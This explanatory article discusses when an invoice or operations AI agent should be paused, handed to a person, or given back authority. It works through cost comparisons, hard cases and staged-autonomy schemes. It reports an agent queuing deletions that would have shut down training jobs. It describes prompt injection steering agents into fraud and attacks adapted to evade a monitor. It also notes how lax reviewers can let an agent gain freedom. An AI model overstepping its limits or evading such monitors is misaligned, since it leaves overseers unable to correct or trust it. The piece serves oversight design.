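| Refuse without asking | £200 | £98 | £102 | £1,020 |
| Hand the task to a person | £190 | £105 | £85 | £1,750 |

Asking even the inattentive reviewer has a net benefit after paying for their time. But refusing every action without asking has more than four times that benefit, so the low cost of asking isn't enough to justify it. With these figures, a reviewer who wrongly refuses 14% of good actions has to catch about 59% of bad ones for asking to be better than refusing everything. If wrongly refusing a good action costs £500 instead of £100, refusing everything does more harm than good, and asking either reviewer is better.

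For a single action, asking the careful reviewer is better than a handoff, because whoever takes over has to learn the whole task to make one decision. Each further action adds £185 to the benefit of a handoff but only £136 to the benefit of asking, so a handoff is better from the third action onwards. A pause is therefore enough if only one payment looks wrong, but the company should hand the task over if the agent's next ten payments are all suspect.

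That result depends heavily on the recipient. Handing one action to a clerk who catches only 14% of bad actions avoids £28 of losses but costs £105, leaving the company £77 worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Five hard cases

A payment to a new account calls for a pause, as long as the clerk checks something beyond the invoice. The agent's judgement isn't in doubt, and the payment can usually wait a day while the clerk phones the supplier. The clerk should use a number already on file, because a fraudster would have changed the one on the invoice too. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends a fixed rule that sends all payments above a set amount to a person. A £5,000 limit would miss the £4,200 timber invoice, so the company also needs a rule for new accounts. If its clerks approve nearly everything, it should block payments to new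 accounts until someone has recorded the phone call.

When a deletion is already in progress, the company should stop it first and ask the user afterwards, because files would keep disappearing while the user read the question. The agent can resume a deletion that it should have finished, but it may not be able to restore the files. The best time to step in is before the deletion starts. Anthropic reports that during a long session at the company, Claude queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and the reviewing model flagged the commands before they ran. Whether the agent should keep its authority after a stop depends on why it was deleting the files. A correction may be enough if it misread a folder name, but someone else should take over if it ignored an instruction not to delete anything.

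An agent that is following planted instructions should lose its authority at once. Its explanations and the facts in its requests may come from the attacker, so even a careful user could approve a fraud. Detecting these attacks is the weak point. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor against attacks adapted to evade it, the agent carried out 12 forbidden actions in 120 runs instead of six. But a false alarm needn't do much harm if the company first cuts the agent back to read-only access. Whoever takes over should also remove the planted text and start a new agent, because the old one still has the instructions in its context.

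When nobody is on duty at night, an agent can neither get a person's consent nor hand control to one. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises companies to sort actions in advance by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones run and notify an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. An invoice agent could therefore keep matching invoices overnight and hold doubtful payments until morning. If the agent's judgement comes into doubt during the night, a fixed procedure should take over. A task that can't wait and has no such procedure shouldn't run at night without someone on call.

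Some tasks are dangerous to leave half done. For example, an agent replacing the passwords on a company's servers might have changed half of them without yet saving the new ones in the company's password store. Ending the process then could lock everyone out. If the agent is only unsure about the next server, it can save the new passwords and then pause. If its judgement is in doubt, the harness should first copy the new passwords somewhere the agent can't alter, and then withdraw its access. A distrusted agent should continue only if nothing else can reach a safe state in time, and it should keep only the permissions needed for that. An agent should get approval for such a task before starting it, when refusing is still harmless.

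### Restoring authority

After a handoff, the company has to decide whether the agent can have its authority back. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires that someone has resolved the problem and that someone has renewed the agent's authority. Restarting the agent meets neither requirement. If a planted instruction caused the problem, the company has to find out how the instruction reached the agent and test the fix.

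In Yan and colleagues' model, the risk of another error can stay high after a run of errors, even when the work looks normal again, so continued checking may be worthwhile. In their simulations, the best share of time under human control depended heavily on how strongly errors led to further errors. When the agent began in control, that share was 0.9% at half the baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. When handoff costs were higher, the simulated supervisor left control with whoever had it at the start. A company with a clumsy handoff process may likewise leave a bad agent in charge for too long, then leave it idle after it has been repaired. The model covers gradual changes in supervision, and Yan and colleagues note that a critical incident may need an immediate override.

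An agent can regain authority in stages. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system with four levels. At the first, probation, the agent can only read and list data. At the second it can also write, but a person must approve high-risk actions. At the third it can execute and modify things while the system flags anomalies for review. At the fourth it has full access, and its actions are checked only afterwards. The system scores the agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. To move up, the agent has to stay above the required score for all 50. It moves down as soon as its safety score falls too low or the system detects a planted instruction.

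The main objection is that a good record on easy tasks does little to predict how an agent will handle hard ones. An agent in AWS's system leaves probation largely because of its record of reading and listing data, which is weak evidence that it can be trusted to change anything. Even among payments, hard cases may be rare. If one invoice in a hundred has a changed account number, there is a 60% chance that a run of 50 invoices contains none.

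Fifty actions is also a small sample. An agent with a 2% chance of a serious mistake on each action has about a 36% chance of completing 50 without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below one in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 actions in a row without a serious mistake. Even then, a clean record may reflect careful supervisors or incomplete reporting more than the agent's reliability.

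AWS's system partly addresses the objection by planting artificial cases in the agent's work and checking which tools it uses. It also tests each new version against attacks, and a single unauthorized tool call blocks the release. But the agent's safety score also depends on how often people reject its proposals, which makes the score vulnerable to confirmation fatigue. When people reject 30% of the proposals, the score can't exceed 70. A clerk who approves everything never triggers that limit, so poor supervision can help an agent gain more freedom.

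Easy tasks still provide some evidence, since an agent that fails at them isn't ready for harder ones. But the company should restore authority separately for each kind of action, using evidence about that kind. The invoice agent could first draft payments for the clerk to make, with the company planting altered account numbers in some of them. If the agent holds those payments and drafts the rest correctly, it can go back to paying accounts already on file. The clerk should keep control of new accounts until the agent has handled enough of them under supervision. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.
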